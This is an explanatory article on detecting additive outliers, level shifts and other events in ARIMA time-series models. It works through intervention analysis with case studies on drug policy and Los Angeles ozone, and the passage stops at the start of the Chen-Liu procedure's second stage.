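# Level shifts and additive outliers in time-series forecasting

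## What additive outliers and level shifts are

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a country's monthly retail sales or the number of drivers hurt on its roads each month. To forecast one, a statistician fits a model to past values and uses it to project future ones. Most series contain a few values that have little to do with the pattern in the rest. An additive outlier (AO) is an event that changes only one observation, such as a strike that shuts a factory in March and causes output to collapse before it returns to normal in April. A level shift (LS) is an event that moves the series up or down by a fixed amount from one date onward, such as a safety law after which casualty figures drop and stay down.

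Additive outliers and level shifts are both common in economic data. *Detecting Level Shifts in Time Series* (Balke, 1991) cites a study by Balke and Fomby that found outliers or level shifts in almost all of fifteen macroeconomic series, often at the dates of wars, strikes and policy changes.

### The baseline model

A value is an outlier only relative to a prediction from a baseline model, which is a model of the series' ordinary behaviour. For example, the U.S. Census Bureau's manual for its seasonal-adjustment program X-13ARIMA-SEATS lists the monthly sales of household appliance stores from July 1972 on. Sales rise 38 per cent from November 1972 to December, from 568 to 785. The December value is not an outlier, because sales rise sharply every December and fall back every January, and any sensible baseline model accounts for this pattern.

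Easter is a less obvious example of the same point, since it falls in March in some years and April in others. *New Capabilities and Methods of the X-12-ARIMA Seasonal-Adjustment Program* (Findley, Monsell and colleagues, 1998) reports that in series with a strong Easter effect, Marches and Aprils are often identified as outliers if the model has no term for Easter. With the term included, they are no longer outliers, even though the data haven't changed.

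The simplest useful baseline is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each value depends on the one before it. Take a series with mean 10 and coefficient 0.5:

yₜ = 10 + 0.5(yₜ₋₁ − 10) + aₜ

Here yₜ is the value in period t. Half of last period's distance from 10 carries over into this period. The last term, aₜ, is an unpredictable random shock with mean zero, unrelated to earlier shocks. If last period's value was 12, the model predicts 11. If the observed value is then 11.8, the residual, which is the observation minus the fitted model's one-step prediction, is 0.8.

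Each residual would equal the random shock if the analyst knew the true mean and coefficient and nothing unusual had happened. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the mean and coefficient from the data. Chen and Liu (1993) point out in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* that the effect of an unusual event gets into the residuals along with the shocks.

Ordinary shocks have after-effects too. A shock of 4 lifts this series from 10 to 14. If no other shocks arrive, the series then falls to 12, 11 and 10.5, and continues towards 10. This is the normal response of an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5 to any shock, large or small.

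The AR(1) belongs to the ARIMA family (the letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average). An ARIMA model predicts a series, or its changes, from its own past values and past random shocks. Statisticians write these models with the backshift operator B, which moves a series back by one period: Byₜ = yₜ₋₁, B²yₜ = yₜ₋₂, and so on. Multiplying a series by 1 − B therefore turns it into its period-to-period changes. In this notation the AR(1) becomes

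(1 − 0.5B)(yₜ − 10) = aₜ

We can treat B much like an ordinary number. Dividing both sides by 1 − 0.5B gives yₜ − 10 = aₜ/(1 − 0.5B), and 1/(1 − 0.5B) expands as a geometric series into 1 + 0.5B + 0.25B² + 0.125B³ and so on. These weights follow the same pattern as the earlier descent from 14. A shock counts in full in its own period, half in the next, and a quarter in the one after.

Real baselines are longer but use the same parts. For the logarithm of appliance sales, and after an allowance for which weekdays each month contains, the Census Bureau's manual uses

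(1 − B)(1 − B¹²)yₜ = (1 − θB)(1 − ΘB¹²)aₜ

The left side compares this month's change with the change in the same month a year earlier, so a December jump becomes part of the prediction. On the right side, random shocks from last month and about a year ago also affect this month, with weights that depend on two estimated numbers, θ and Θ. Models of this sort date from the 1970s and are still used. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review by some eighty specialists, counts ARIMA among the older methods that remain valuable alongside machine learning.

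### Four types of event

Let yₜ now stand for what the series would have been without the event, and y*ₜ for what the statistician observes. Then

y*ₜ = yₜ + ω L(B) Iₜ

where Iₜ equals 1 at the date of the event and 0 at every other date, ω is the size of the event, and L(B) is the shape of its effect over time. Chen and Liu sort events into four types according to L(B).

For an additive outlier, L(B) is 1, so the event adds ω to one observation only. For a level shift, L(B) is 1/(1 − B), which expands into 1 + B + B² + …, so the event adds ω to that observation and every later one. The effect of a temporary change (TC) starts at full size and fades at a fixed rate; at the rate Chen and Liu recommend, L(B) is 1/(1 − 0.7B). The remaining type, the innovational outlier (IO), is an unusually large random shock, or "innovation", which spreads to later values as every other shock does. Its L(B)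 is therefore the baseline model's response to a shock, which for the AR(1) above is 1/(1 − 0.5B).

Suppose an event of size 4 hits that AR(1) series in period 1, when the series stands at its mean of 10, and suppose all other random shocks are zero. The observed values are then:

| Type of event | L(B) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier (AO) | 1 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
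| Level shift (LS) | 1/(1 − B) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Temporary change (TC) | 1/(1 − 0.7B) | 14 | 12.8 | 11.96 | 11.37 | 10.96 |
| Innovational outlier (IO) | 1/(1 − 0.5B) | 14 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 | 10.25 |

All four rows start with 14, so an event in the last observation of a series could be of any type. Chen and Liu note that no calculation on the data can determine which type it is.

The rows differ from period 2 onward. Newcomers most often miss the difference between additive and innovational outliers, because both begin as a single surprising number. After an innovational outlier, the AR(1) continues to predict well; it predicts 12 for period 2, and the actual value is 12. After an additive outlier, it also predicts 12, but the actual value is 10, so one outlier causes two prediction errors, first +4 and then −2. A misprint behaves like an additive outlier, because a wrong figure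 in the record for March doesn't affect what happens in April.

A temporary change has the shape 1/(1 − δB), where δ is the share of the effect that survives from one period to the next. It is an additive outlier when δ = 0 and a level shift when δ = 1. Chen and Liu's δ = 0.7 is a convention that the analyst may change. At that value, about half the effect has gone after two periods and about 97 per cent after ten. If the AR(1) coefficient had been 0.7 instead of 0.5, the rows for the temporary change and the innovational outlier would have been identical.

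The label does not always have this meaning in software. *Detecting Outliers*, a page in the manual for SAS's statistics package, describes the temporary event as a level shift that stays at full size for a set number of periods and then vanishes.

Additive outliers, level shifts and temporary changes each affect the observed series in the same way whatever the baseline model. The effect of an innovational outlier depends on the model, and Chen and Liu work through several cases. In a stationary model such as the AR(1), which returns to a fixed mean, the effect dies away. In an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, where changes in the series depend on the current shock and the previous one, the effect is an initial jump followed by a permanent shift of a different size. With θ = 0.6, an event of 4 adds 4 in the first period and 1.6 in every later period. In one purely seasonal model for monthly data, an innovational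 outlier in January raises every later January and no other month. In a random walk, where each value is the previous value plus a shock, a shock moves the current value and all later ones by its full size, a response written as 1/(1 − B), so an innovational outlier is the same as a level shift.

Whether an event is an additive outlier or a level shift also depends on whether the analyst models a quantity or its growth. Balke studies hourly pay in American nonfarm businesses through the quarterly change in its logarithm, which is roughly its growth rate, and finds an additive outlier of 0.013 in the first quarter of 1960, or about 1.3 percentage points of extra growth in that quarter. The next quarter's growth did not offset the gain, so the same event is a level shift in pay itself. Balke also finds a level shift in the growth rate in the second quarter of 1982, a drop of about 1.2 percentage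 points a quarter, and links it to the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation under Paul Volcker. On a chart of pay itself, that event appears as a change in slope rather than a jump.

Many real events fit none of the four shapes. *Intervention Analysis*, a set of course notes from Florida State University, describes an event that moves a series to a new level over several periods instead of at once. Findley and colleagues describe cash rebates on American cars in the 1980s, which pushed sales up for a month or two and then down for a month or two, presumably because buyers had brought their purchases forward. Chen and Liu say that combinations of the four types can usually approximate such responses. A rebate, for instance, would be one or two positive additive outliers followed by one or two negative ones.

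### Where the classification came from

A. J. Fox distinguished additive from innovational outliers in 1972. Three years later, George Box and George Tiao published intervention analysis, which estimates the effect of an event by adding a pulse or step variable to a time-series model. The pulse, which is 1 on one date and 0 on all others, can represent an additive outlier, and the step, which is 0 before a date and 1 from then on, can represent a level shift. But the analyst must know when the event happened and what kind it was, and Balke observes that in practice analysts seldom know either.

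In the 1980s, analysts began searching for level shifts as well as outliers. Findley and colleagues credit two 1983 papers, one by Chang and Tiao and one by William Bell of the Census Bureau, with showing how to detect both additive outliers and level shifts using regression models with ARIMA errors. In 1988 Ruey Tsay combined additive outliers, innovational outliers and level shifts in a single search procedure that tests every date for every type. Balke calls it a unified treatment but criticises its performance when the series contains a level shift. Chen and Liu's 1993 list of four types also includes the temporary change.

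The terms on their list are still in use, but programs differ in how many of the types they cover. López-de-Lacalle's *Detection of Outliers in Time Series* documents an R package that builds on Chen and Liu's procedure and covers all four types, plus a level shift that affects only one season of the year. Most of the default settings described in *SA*, the guide to the seasonal-adjustment program JDemetra+, search for additive outliers, level shifts and temporary changes, but not innovational outliers. The Census Bureau's program searches for additive outliers and level shifts, with an optional test for level shifts that later reverse.

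### Two practical questions

After finding an event, an analyst still has to decide whether the process that generates the series has changed and how to handle the event in the forecast.

A level shift can come from a change in how data are collected rather than in what they measure. Findley and colleagues plot the quarterly net income of American retailers, which drops steeply in the first quarter of 1982 because a government action under the Paperwork Reduction Act had removed smaller companies from the survey. Their program uses a step variable to move the earlier figures to the new level, leaving the recent ones unchanged. But the seasonal pattern of the remaining firms also looks different from the old one, and steadier, and a step variable cannot correct that. SAS similarly warns that some level shifts come with a change in the mechanism behind the observations, in which case separate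 stretches of the data may need separate models. Econometricians call a lasting change in the parameters of the generating process a structural change, and a change in the mean is its simplest case.

If 14 is the latest observation, the right forecast for the next period is 10, 12, 12.8 or 14, depending on the type of event, as the second column of values in the table shows. Classifying the event correctly can matter just as much when there are many later observations. Balke examines the monthly number of car drivers killed or seriously injured in the United Kingdom from 1969 to 1984. A seat-belt law took effect in February 1983. Tsay's procedure classifies the fall in casualties as an innovational outlier, a drop of about 25 per cent that then fades. Balke's modified version of the search instead finds a level shift, a permanent drop of about 18 per cent starting in January 1983. Balke thinks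 the level shift is much more plausible, and it is hard to disagree, given that the law stayed in force. A forecast for 1985 from the first model would have shown casualties rising back towards their old level.

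## Testing for an event at a known date

An analyst who knows when an event happened, as with the British seat-belt law, only needs to estimate how far the series moved and judge whether ordinary random shocks could have moved it as much. Intervention analysis does both. Box and Tiao applied it to Los Angeles smog and the consumer price index in their original 1975 paper, *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems*.

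### From the date to the estimate

For example, from 1 January 2014 the Australian government ended refills on new prescriptions for the 25 mg tablet of quetiapine, an antipsychotic, to discourage doctors from prescribing it for unapproved purposes. Prescriptions could previously include up to five refills. Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, estimate the policy's effect from 48 monthly counts of packs dispensed, the last 12 of them after the change.

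Before fitting a model, the analyst takes the date from the policy rather than from a chart of the data, and then chooses the shape of the effect. Schaffer and colleagues expected an immediate drop and a continuing decline, presumably because older prescriptions still had refills left, so they used a step and a ramp. The ramp equals 0 before the date and then rises 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The next step is to choose a baseline model. *On Analyzing the Effects of Policy Interventions* (Hibbs, 1974) recommends basing the choice on observations from before the event, since the event cannot have affected them. If the effect is brief, the analyst can also use observations from well after it ends. The baseline for quetiapine needed a seasonal pattern. Australians who reach a yearly spending limit pay less for medicines until the end of December, so they stock up, and dispensing falls every January.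 The policy also began in January, so without a seasonal pattern in the model, the usual fall would have been mistaken for an effect of the policy.

The computer then estimates the size of the effect and the ARIMA coefficients together. Estimating them separately is risky because an ARIMA model fitted to the whole series without the step would treat the drop as a very large random shock, which would distort its coefficients. Joint estimation also gives each effect a standard error. Schaffer and colleagues found a step of −3,285 packs a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4,465 to −2,104, and a further fall of 1,397 packs each month. In January 2014 pharmacies therefore dispensed 4,682 fewer packs than the model predicts without the policy, and by December the gap was about 20,000.

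Finally, the analyst checks whether the residuals look like unrelated random shocks, as they should if the model is adequate. Hibbs describes a test that squares the correlations between residuals one period apart, two periods apart and so on, adds them up and multiplies the sum by the length of the series. A large result means that the model has missed a pattern and the standard errors are unreliable. A later version, the Ljung-Box test, gave a p-value of 0.50 for the quetiapine model, so there was no sign of a missed pattern.

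### The general form and what each shape means

The previous section wrote the observed series y*ₜ as the undisturbed series yₜ plus an event of size ω and shape L(B). Intervention analysis makes the size and shape a ratio of two polynomials in B:

y*ₜ = [ω(B)/δ(B)] Xₜ₋ᵦ + yₜ

ω(B) = ω₀ + ω₁B + … + ωₕBʰ

δ(B) = 1 − δ₁B − … − δᵣBʳ

Here Xₜ is the pulse or step, yₜ follows the ARIMA baseline, and b is the number of periods before the event has any effect. The numerator gives the effect a separate weight in each of its first few periods. The denominator controls how much of the effect carries over from one period to the next. Most applications need only ω₀ and at most one δ. The table shows the effect on the series when ω₀ is 4.

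| Input | Ratio | Effect in periods 1 to 4 | Eventual effect | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Additive outlier |
| Pulse | 4/(1 − 0.5B) | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 0 | Temporary change |
| Step | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | Level shift |
| Step | 4/(1 − 0.5B) | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 | 8 | Gradual move to a new level |
| Step | 4/(1 − B) | 4, 8, 12, 16 | No limit | Change of slope |

For a step, the eventual effect is the sum of the ω's divided by 1 minus the sum of the δ's, which in the fourth row is 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8. This formula holds only if the effect settles down, which with a single δ means that δ must lie between −1 and 1. At δ = 1 the effect grows for ever. Hibbs suggests using δ = 1 when the series changes so slowly that it reaches its new level long after the data end, but it is a poor basis for a long forecast. Schaffer and colleagues likewise limit their findings to the period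 they studied, and a fall of 1,397 packs every month would eventually take quetiapine dispensing below zero.

A second term in the numerator helps when the event falls in the middle of a period. The software company Estima uses the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 as an example. In monthly averages of the S&P 500 index, more than half of the October figure comes from days before the crash, so the full drop appears only in November. A numerator of ω₀ + ω₁B allows the drop to occur over two months.

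Analysts disagree about how to choose the shape of an event's effect. *Intervention Analysis*, the Florida State course notes, recommends comparing the pattern of change in the data with known patterns, though it also allows for intuition about what the event should do. Schaffer and colleagues recommend hypothesizing the shape in advance and using the data only to choose among a few candidates. Their advice is safer because a shape chosen to match the data will also match some of the noise, and the standard error doesn't account for how the shape was chosen.

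### Why a comparison of averages is not enough

Comparing the average before the date with the average after it is simpler than using an ARIMA model. Suppose a series has 50 observations before an event and 50 after, a standard deviation of 1 around its level, and averages that differ by 0.5. If the observations are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The t-statistic is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold of about 2.

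Now suppose the series is an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5. High values tend to follow high values, so a lucky run can raise the average of 50 observations with no event at all. McLeod and Vingilis (2005), in *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, treat a step intervention as this same comparison of two samples, but with autocorrelated errors. The variance of the estimated shift then grows by a factor equal to the sum of the autocorrelations at all lags, in both directions:

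1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3

The standard error grows by a factor of √3 (about 1.73), to 0.35, and t falls to about 1.4. The apparently clear shift is well within the range of chance. Fifty such observations carry about as much information about the level as 17 independent ones, and a difference of 0.5 would need more than 90 observations on each side to reach the threshold.

More data after the event can't always make up for a short record before it, because the old level stays uncertain and so does the estimated size of the shift. McLeod and Vingilis calculate that with the same coefficient of 0.5 and about 25 observations before the event, a shift must be at least 1.1 standard deviations to have a 90 per cent chance of detection, however long the analyst waits.

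A step is even harder to detect when the baseline is a random walk. The step affects only one period-to-period change, and the other changes give no information about its size, so the standard error of the estimated step never falls below the standard deviation of a single random shock.

### Los Angeles ozone

The best-known application is Box and Tiao's study of monthly ozone levels in downtown Los Angeles from January 1955 to December 1972. The average over the first three years was about 5.3 parts per hundred million, the unit given in the documentation of the R dataset *ozone* (2019).

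Deutsch, Sims and Pfeifer (1979) describe the events and the model in *Identification and Modeling of Dynamic Intervention Effects Associated with Public Policy Decisions*. In early 1960, a regulation called Rule 63 cut the share of reactive hydrocarbons allowed in local petrol, and the Golden State Freeway opened and drew traffic away from downtown. From 1966, new cars had to have redesigned engines.

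Box and Tiao expected the events of 1960 to lower ozone at once and for good, so they used a step. For the engine rules they expected different effects in summer and winter, because sunlight and the layering of the air differ between the seasons. They also let those effects build up from year to year. The model is

y*ₜ = ω₁X₁ₜ + [ω₂/(1 − B¹²)]X₂ₜ + [ω₃/(1 − B¹²)]X₃ₜ + yₜ

(1 − B¹²)yₜ = (1 − θB)(1 − ΘB¹²)aₜ

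X₁ is 1 from January 1960 onward. From 1966, X₂ is 1 in the months from June to October, and X₃ is 1 in the other months. Dividing by 1 − B¹² adds each month's effect to the total for the same month in earlier years, so the effect in the third summer is three times that in the first.

To fit the model, the analyst multiplies the whole equation by 1 − B¹², which turns the ozone series into changes from a year earlier. The 1960 step must be differenced too. SAS's *An Intervention Model for Ozone Data* warns that otherwise the step would produce a ramp that climbs once a year instead of a single shift. Box and Tiao wanted a yearly climb for the summer and winter variables, so the analyst leaves those two undifferenced.

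The table gives the original estimates, as Deutsch and colleagues report them, beside a later refit by maximum likelihood. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Effect on ozone | Original estimate | SAS refit |
|---|---|---|
| Step from January 1960 | −1.09 (0.13) | −1.33 (0.19) |
| Added each summer from 1966 | −0.25 (0.07) | −0.24 (0.06) |
| Added each winter from 1966 | −0.07 (0.06) | −0.08 (0.05) |

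The 1960 step is about a fifth of the earlier average and more than eight times its standard error. The summer effect adds up to a reduction of 1.75 by 1972, while the winter effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Box and Tiao concluded that ozone fell in 1960 and then fell further each summer after the engine rules, with little or no change in winter. The refit supports these conclusions, although the size of the 1960 step depends somewhat on the estimation method.

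A forecast from this model also needs future values of X₂ and X₃. SAS's forecasts for 1973 keep both variables active, so they assume that ozone will drop by another 0.24 in the summer, which the data up to 1972 do not guarantee.

#### The reanalysis

Deutsch and colleagues objected that a shape chosen in advance may reflect the analyst's bias, so they estimated both the date and the shape from the data. Their algorithm compares each new observation with the earlier ones, and corrects the earlier ones whenever it finds a significant shift. It flagged only the period from July 1966 to August 1967. When they added a temporary shift for those months to the model, its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.52 to 0.73. They concluded that the interventions had no effect.

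That conclusion doesn't follow from their test, because they never estimated a lasting step in January 1960. Their algorithm tests one month at a time, and the standard deviation of a monthly shock in the SAS refit is about 0.8, so a drop of 1.09 is unremarkable in any single month. The drop becomes convincing only when the model pools the 13 years that followed. Their final baseline also takes month-to-month differences, which makes part of every random shock permanent and a real step much harder to detect.

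A second ozone study shows how much testing a specific hypothesis helps. Box and Tiao (1975), in *Comparison of Forecasts and Actuality*, fitted a model to 15 years of data from Azusa, California, and forecast the two years after new car emissions standards took effect at the end of 1970. A general test of whether the 24 forecast errors were too large gave a statistic of 36.0, just below the 5 per cent threshold of 36.4. They then tested for an effect confined to the summer months and twice as large in the second year, when about twice as many cars had the new equipment. This effect accounted for 17.0 of the 36.0, against a threshold of 3.8. Adding a constant drop in level accounted for only 2.5 more. Box and Tiao had already plotted the forecasts against the outcome, so the test was not entirely blind, but they based the shape of the effect on chemistry and car sales.

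### Dates, coincidences and anticipation

The standard error in an intervention analysis assumes that the analyst would have tested the same date whatever the data looked like. Someone who spots a drop on a chart and then tests for a step at that point breaks this assumption. Suppose an analyst runs independent tests at 20 dates in a series where nothing has happened, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Tests for steps at neighbouring dates overlap, so the figure is lower, but reporting only the most striking date still overstates the evidence. Trying several delays causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Schaffer and colleagues recommend fixing a plausible range of delays beforehand and using the data to choose only within that range.

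Even an honestly chosen date can coincide with another event. The ozone model estimates a single effect for January 1960, and refining the ARIMA terms cannot separate the effect of Rule 63 from that of the freeway. Hibbs points out that the method does not model the causes behind a series. The usual safeguard is a control series, which the same outside influences would affect but the intervention would not.

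Controls can be hard to interpret, however. Deutsch and colleagues used injury accidents in North Dakota as a control for an alcohol safety programme that South Dakota began in January 1972. They found no shift in South Dakota, but accidents in North Dakota jumped that September, and the increase then slowly faded. The programme may have done nothing, or something may have raised accidents across the region while the programme protected South Dakota. Deutsch and colleagues wanted more data before drawing a conclusion about the policy.

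People may also react before the official date. When Australia announced tighter rules for the sedative alprazolam, prescribing began to fall before the rules took effect, according to Schaffer and colleagues. A step at the official date would understate the effect, because the earlier data already contain part of it. If people stockpile instead, sales rise just before the date and the estimated drop is too large. When the announcement date is known, the analyst can add a separate variable for the months between announcement and enforcement.

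### Pregabalin in Egypt

A recent study of pregabalin sales in Egypt shows both the strengths of the method and several of these difficulties. Egypt made the painkiller a controlled drug in August 2019 because of widespread misuse. *Impact of pregabalin reclassification as a controlled substance in Egypt* (Santhireswaran, LaRue and colleagues, 2025) analyses quarterly retail sales from 2012 to 2023. For pregabalin and its close relative gabapentin combined, it estimates a pulse of −0.894 on a logarithmic scale (standard error 0.065), a temporary drop of about 59 per cent. It also estimates a ramp of −0.115 a quarter, which roughly cancels the earlier growth of 0.095 a quarter.

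The pulse was temporary because buyers switched drugs. Pregabalin sales fell by 99 per cent within three months and stayed down, while gabapentin sales had risen almost sevenfold after a year. These two level shifts eventually offset each other, so the drugs' total sales dipped only temporarily.

The result for opioids is weaker. Santhireswaran and colleagues estimate a step of 1.57 units per 1,000 people (standard error 0.61), about a quarter of the earlier level. But sales rose by only 8 per cent in the first three months and by 49 per cent after a year, which looks more like a gradual response than a step. The one-year figure also falls during the pandemic, in mid-2020, and the study's design assumes that no other outside event affected sales. Indicators for the phases of the pandemic, like those Katz and Savage (2025) use for the length of Airbnb stays in *Slomads Rising*, might help.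 But the pandemic began only two or three quarters after the new rule, so the model would have little data to separate their effects.

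## Searching for events at unknown dates

An analyst who doesn't know whether or when an event happened can treat every date as a candidate. A program estimates the size of each type of event at each date, divides it by its standard error, and compares the largest ratio with a critical value. Chen and Liu test their procedure on 153 months of variety-store sales, so checking every month for four types of event takes about 600 tests. The program has to repeat the tests whenever it finds an event, because removing one event changes the statistics for the others.

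The usual method fits an ARIMA model once and then works with its residuals, because fitting a separate model for every test would take a lot of computing. Each type of event leaves a different pattern in the residuals.

### The trace of an event in the residuals

An ARIMA model's one-step prediction is a weighted sum of earlier observations. If the series is measured from its mean, the residuals are therefore

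eₜ = π(B)y*ₜ, where π(B) = 1 − π₁B − π₂B² − …

For the AR(1) with coefficient 0.5, π(B) is 1 − 0.5B, so π₁ is 0.5 and the later weights are zero.

The observed series is y*ₜ = yₜ + ωL(B)Iₜ, as before. Applying π(B) to both sides turns the undisturbed series yₜ back into its random shocks aₜ, which leaves

eₜ = ωπ(B)L(B)Iₜ + aₜ

The residuals are therefore the random shocks plus ω times a fixed pattern, xₜ = π(B)L(B)Iₜ, which we call the trace of the event. The trace is zero before the event, and its later values depend on the type of event.

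For an innovational outlier, L(B) is 1/π(B), so the two polynomials cancel and the trace is 1, 0, 0 and so on. For an additive outlier, L(B) is 1 and the trace is 1, −π₁, −π₂ and so on. For a level shift, the trace is π(B)/(1 − B). Dividing by 1 − B gives a running total, so the values are 1, 1 − π₁, 1 − π₁ − π₂ and so on. For a temporary change, the trace starts at 1, and each later value is 0.7 times the previous value, minus the next π weight.

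| Type of event | Trace | Values for the AR(1) with coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovational outlier | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Additive outlier | π(B) | 1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Level shift | π(B)/(1 − B) | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Temporary change | π(B)/(1 − 0.7B) | 1, 0.2, 0.14, 0.098, 0.069, 0.048 |

The level shift affects forecast errors the longest because the model keeps using the old mean. After a shift from 10 to 14, the AR(1) predicts 12 every period, halfway back to the old mean. The series stays at 14, so each forecast is 2 too low until the data end.

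### Four statistics for one date

The equation eₜ = ωxₜ + aₜ is a regression with one explanatory variable and no intercept. Least squares gives

ω̂ = Σeₜxₜ / Σxₜ²

with both sums running from the suspected date to the end of the series. If σ is the standard deviation of a random shock, the standard error of ω̂ is σ/√Σxₜ². The test statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error:

τ = ω̂√Σxₜ² / σ

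Suppose the AR(1) has σ = 1, and the residuals from the suspected date to the end of the series are 4.2, 2.3, 1.8, 2.4, 1.6 and 2.1. The table shows the sums for each type.

| Type | Σeₜxₜ | Σxₜ² | Effect ω̂ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 4.2 + 0.5 × (2.3 + 1.8 + 2.4 + 1.6 + 2.1) = 9.30 | 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25 | 4.13 | 6.20 |
| Temporary change | 4.2 + 0.460 + 0.252 + 0.235 + 0.110 + 0.101 = 5.36 | 1 + 0.040 + 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.005 + 0.002 = 1.08 | 4.98 | 5.16 |
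| Innovational outlier | 4.2 | 1 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Additive outlier | 4.2 − 0.5 × 2.3 = 3.05 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 2.44 | 2.73 |

The search selects a level shift of about 4.1. All four types fit the first residual equally well, so only the other five residuals can distinguish them. Those five average 2.04, about half the estimated shift, as expected for a level shift in this model. An additive outlier should have made the second residual negative. If the later residuals had been −2.1 followed by zeros, the additive outlier would have had the largest statistic, 4.70, compared with 2.10 for the level shift.

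With σ = 1, τ² is the amount by which fitting an event reduces the sum of squared residuals. The six squared residuals add up to 38.9. The level shift accounts for 38.4 of this, the temporary change for 26.7, the innovational outlier for 17.6 and the additive outlier for 7.4. In real data, shocks with a standard deviation of 1 would usually leave more unexplained than the 0.5 that the level shift leaves here.

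The same shift produces large statistics at other dates. One period later, the statistic for a level shift is (2.3 + 0.5 × 7.9)/√2 = 4.42. If all the residuals before the suspected date were zero, the level-shift statistic would exceed 3.5 at ten consecutive dates. But there is only one shift, so the program takes the date with the largest statistic, subtracts the estimated trace from the residuals and tests every date again. The statistic one period later then falls from 4.42 to 0.04. Chen and Liu note that this correlation between neighbouring statistics can also cause an event to be dated one period early or late, particularly if the critical value is too low.

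The program also subtracts the estimated effect from the observations. This replaces an innovational outlier with the model's prediction from earlier values, and an additive outlier with an interpolation between the values on either side. In the AR(1) with mean 10, suppose the values before and after the event are 12 and 11. The adjusted observation is then 11 for an innovational outlier and 11.2 for an additive outlier. Neither figure depends on the observed value, so Chen and Liu suggest treating a missing value as an additive outlier.

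### How neighbouring events distort each other

The formula for ω̂ assumes that the series contains no other events. If two events are close together, each distorts the estimate of the other.

Two additive outliers of size 4 in successive periods of the same AR(1) have overlapping effects on the residuals. If all random shocks are zero, the residuals are 4, then 4 − 2 = 2, then −2. Testing the first date alone gives an estimate of (4 − 0.5 × 2)/1.25 = 2.4, which is 40 per cent too low, and testing the second date alone gives the same estimate. Both test statistics are 2.68, whereas an isolated outlier of size 4 would have a statistic of 4.47. A search for additive outliers with a critical value of 3 therefore misses both, because each lowers the other's test statistic, an effect called masking.

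Adding more event types to the search does not solve the problem. For these residuals, an innovational outlier at the first date has a statistic of 4.0, so a search that includes this type would find an event but misclassify it. Two neighbouring outliers in opposite directions instead look larger than they are. If their sizes are 4 and −4, estimating them separately gives 5.6 and −5.6.

Removing one event before estimating the other corrects only part of the error. After the program subtracts an estimated effect of 2.4 at the first date, the estimate for the second rises to 3.36. Starting with the second date would give 3.36 for the first and 2.4 for the second, so the estimates depend on the order. A regression that includes both traces at once gives the correct size, 4, for each event.

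To estimate all events jointly from the start, the program would have to consider every combination of dates and types. With 600 candidates, there are nearly 180,000 pairs and about 36 million sets of three. Chen and Liu think detecting events one at a time may be the only feasible approach, so they do that first and then estimate the effects jointly.

### A robust estimate of the size of ordinary shocks

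The statistic τ also requires a value for σ, which the analyst can estimate only from the residuals, and these contain the events the search is meant to find. A large outlier raises the residuals' ordinary standard deviation and so reduces its own test statistic.

Consider nine residuals: −1.3, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 8.0. Their standard deviation is 2.79, so the last one is only 2.9 standard deviations from zero. Making it larger barely raises this ratio, because the standard deviation grows with it. Even if the last residual were a million, the ratio would stay below 3.

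The common remedy is the median absolute deviation (MAD):

σ̂ = 1.483 × median of |eₜ − ẽ|

where ẽ is the median residual. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the median, and 1.483 is 1 divided by 0.674. In the example, the median is 0.1 and the median distance from it is 0.6, so σ̂ is 0.89. The last residual is now 9 times σ̂, and changing it from 8 to a million would leave σ̂ the same.

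Chen and Liu also consider two alternatives, which take the standard deviation of the residuals after discarding either the largest 5 per cent or only the residual at the date under test. In their simulations, leaving out one residual gives much the same results as the MAD, while trimming 5 per cent gives higher test statistics. The higher statistics are expected because, in a series without outliers, the largest 5 per cent of residuals are ordinary shocks, and discarding them makes σ̂ too small.

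If large shocks are a regular part of a series, a robust σ̂ isn't enough to determine whether an extreme value is an outlier. The factor 1.483 assumes a normal distribution. Chen and Liu also tried their procedure on shocks from an exponential distribution, which produces more extreme values. The procedure detected those values but couldn't distinguish outliers from ordinary observations. An analyst of such a series should be more cautious about attributing every flagged date to an outside event.

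### The Chen-Liu procedure

By 1988 two versions of the one-at-a-time search were available, one by Chang, Tiao and Chen and one by Tsay. Chen and Liu found both effective for large, isolated outliers. Their own procedure keeps the basic search and adds corrections for biased coefficients, masking and false detections.

#### Stage 1: finding candidates

The program fits the ARIMA model to the original series and computes the statistics for every date and event type. If the largest statistic exceeds the critical value, the program removes that event's effect from the residuals and the observations, then searches again with the same ARIMA coefficients. It stops when no statistic exceeds the critical value. Chen and Liu describe this loop as essentially the procedure of Chang, Tiao and Chen.

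The loop relies on coefficients that the program estimated before removing any outliers. Chen and Liu simulated AR(1) series of 100 observations with a true coefficient of 0.6 and an additive outlier of five standard deviations. Their estimates averaged 0.49 when they ignored the outlier and 0.58 when they gave the model the outlier's date and type. A level shift of the same size causes a larger error in the other direction, which makes shifts harder to recognise. The traces depend on the coefficients, so the program looks for the wrong patterns when a coefficient is wrong.

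Stage 1 therefore refits the ARIMA model to the adjusted series after each round and searches again, until a round finds no more events. Better coefficients can reveal events that the first round missed. Chen and Liu say that this alternation between fitting and searching is essentially Tsay's procedure.

#### Stage 2: estimating the events together

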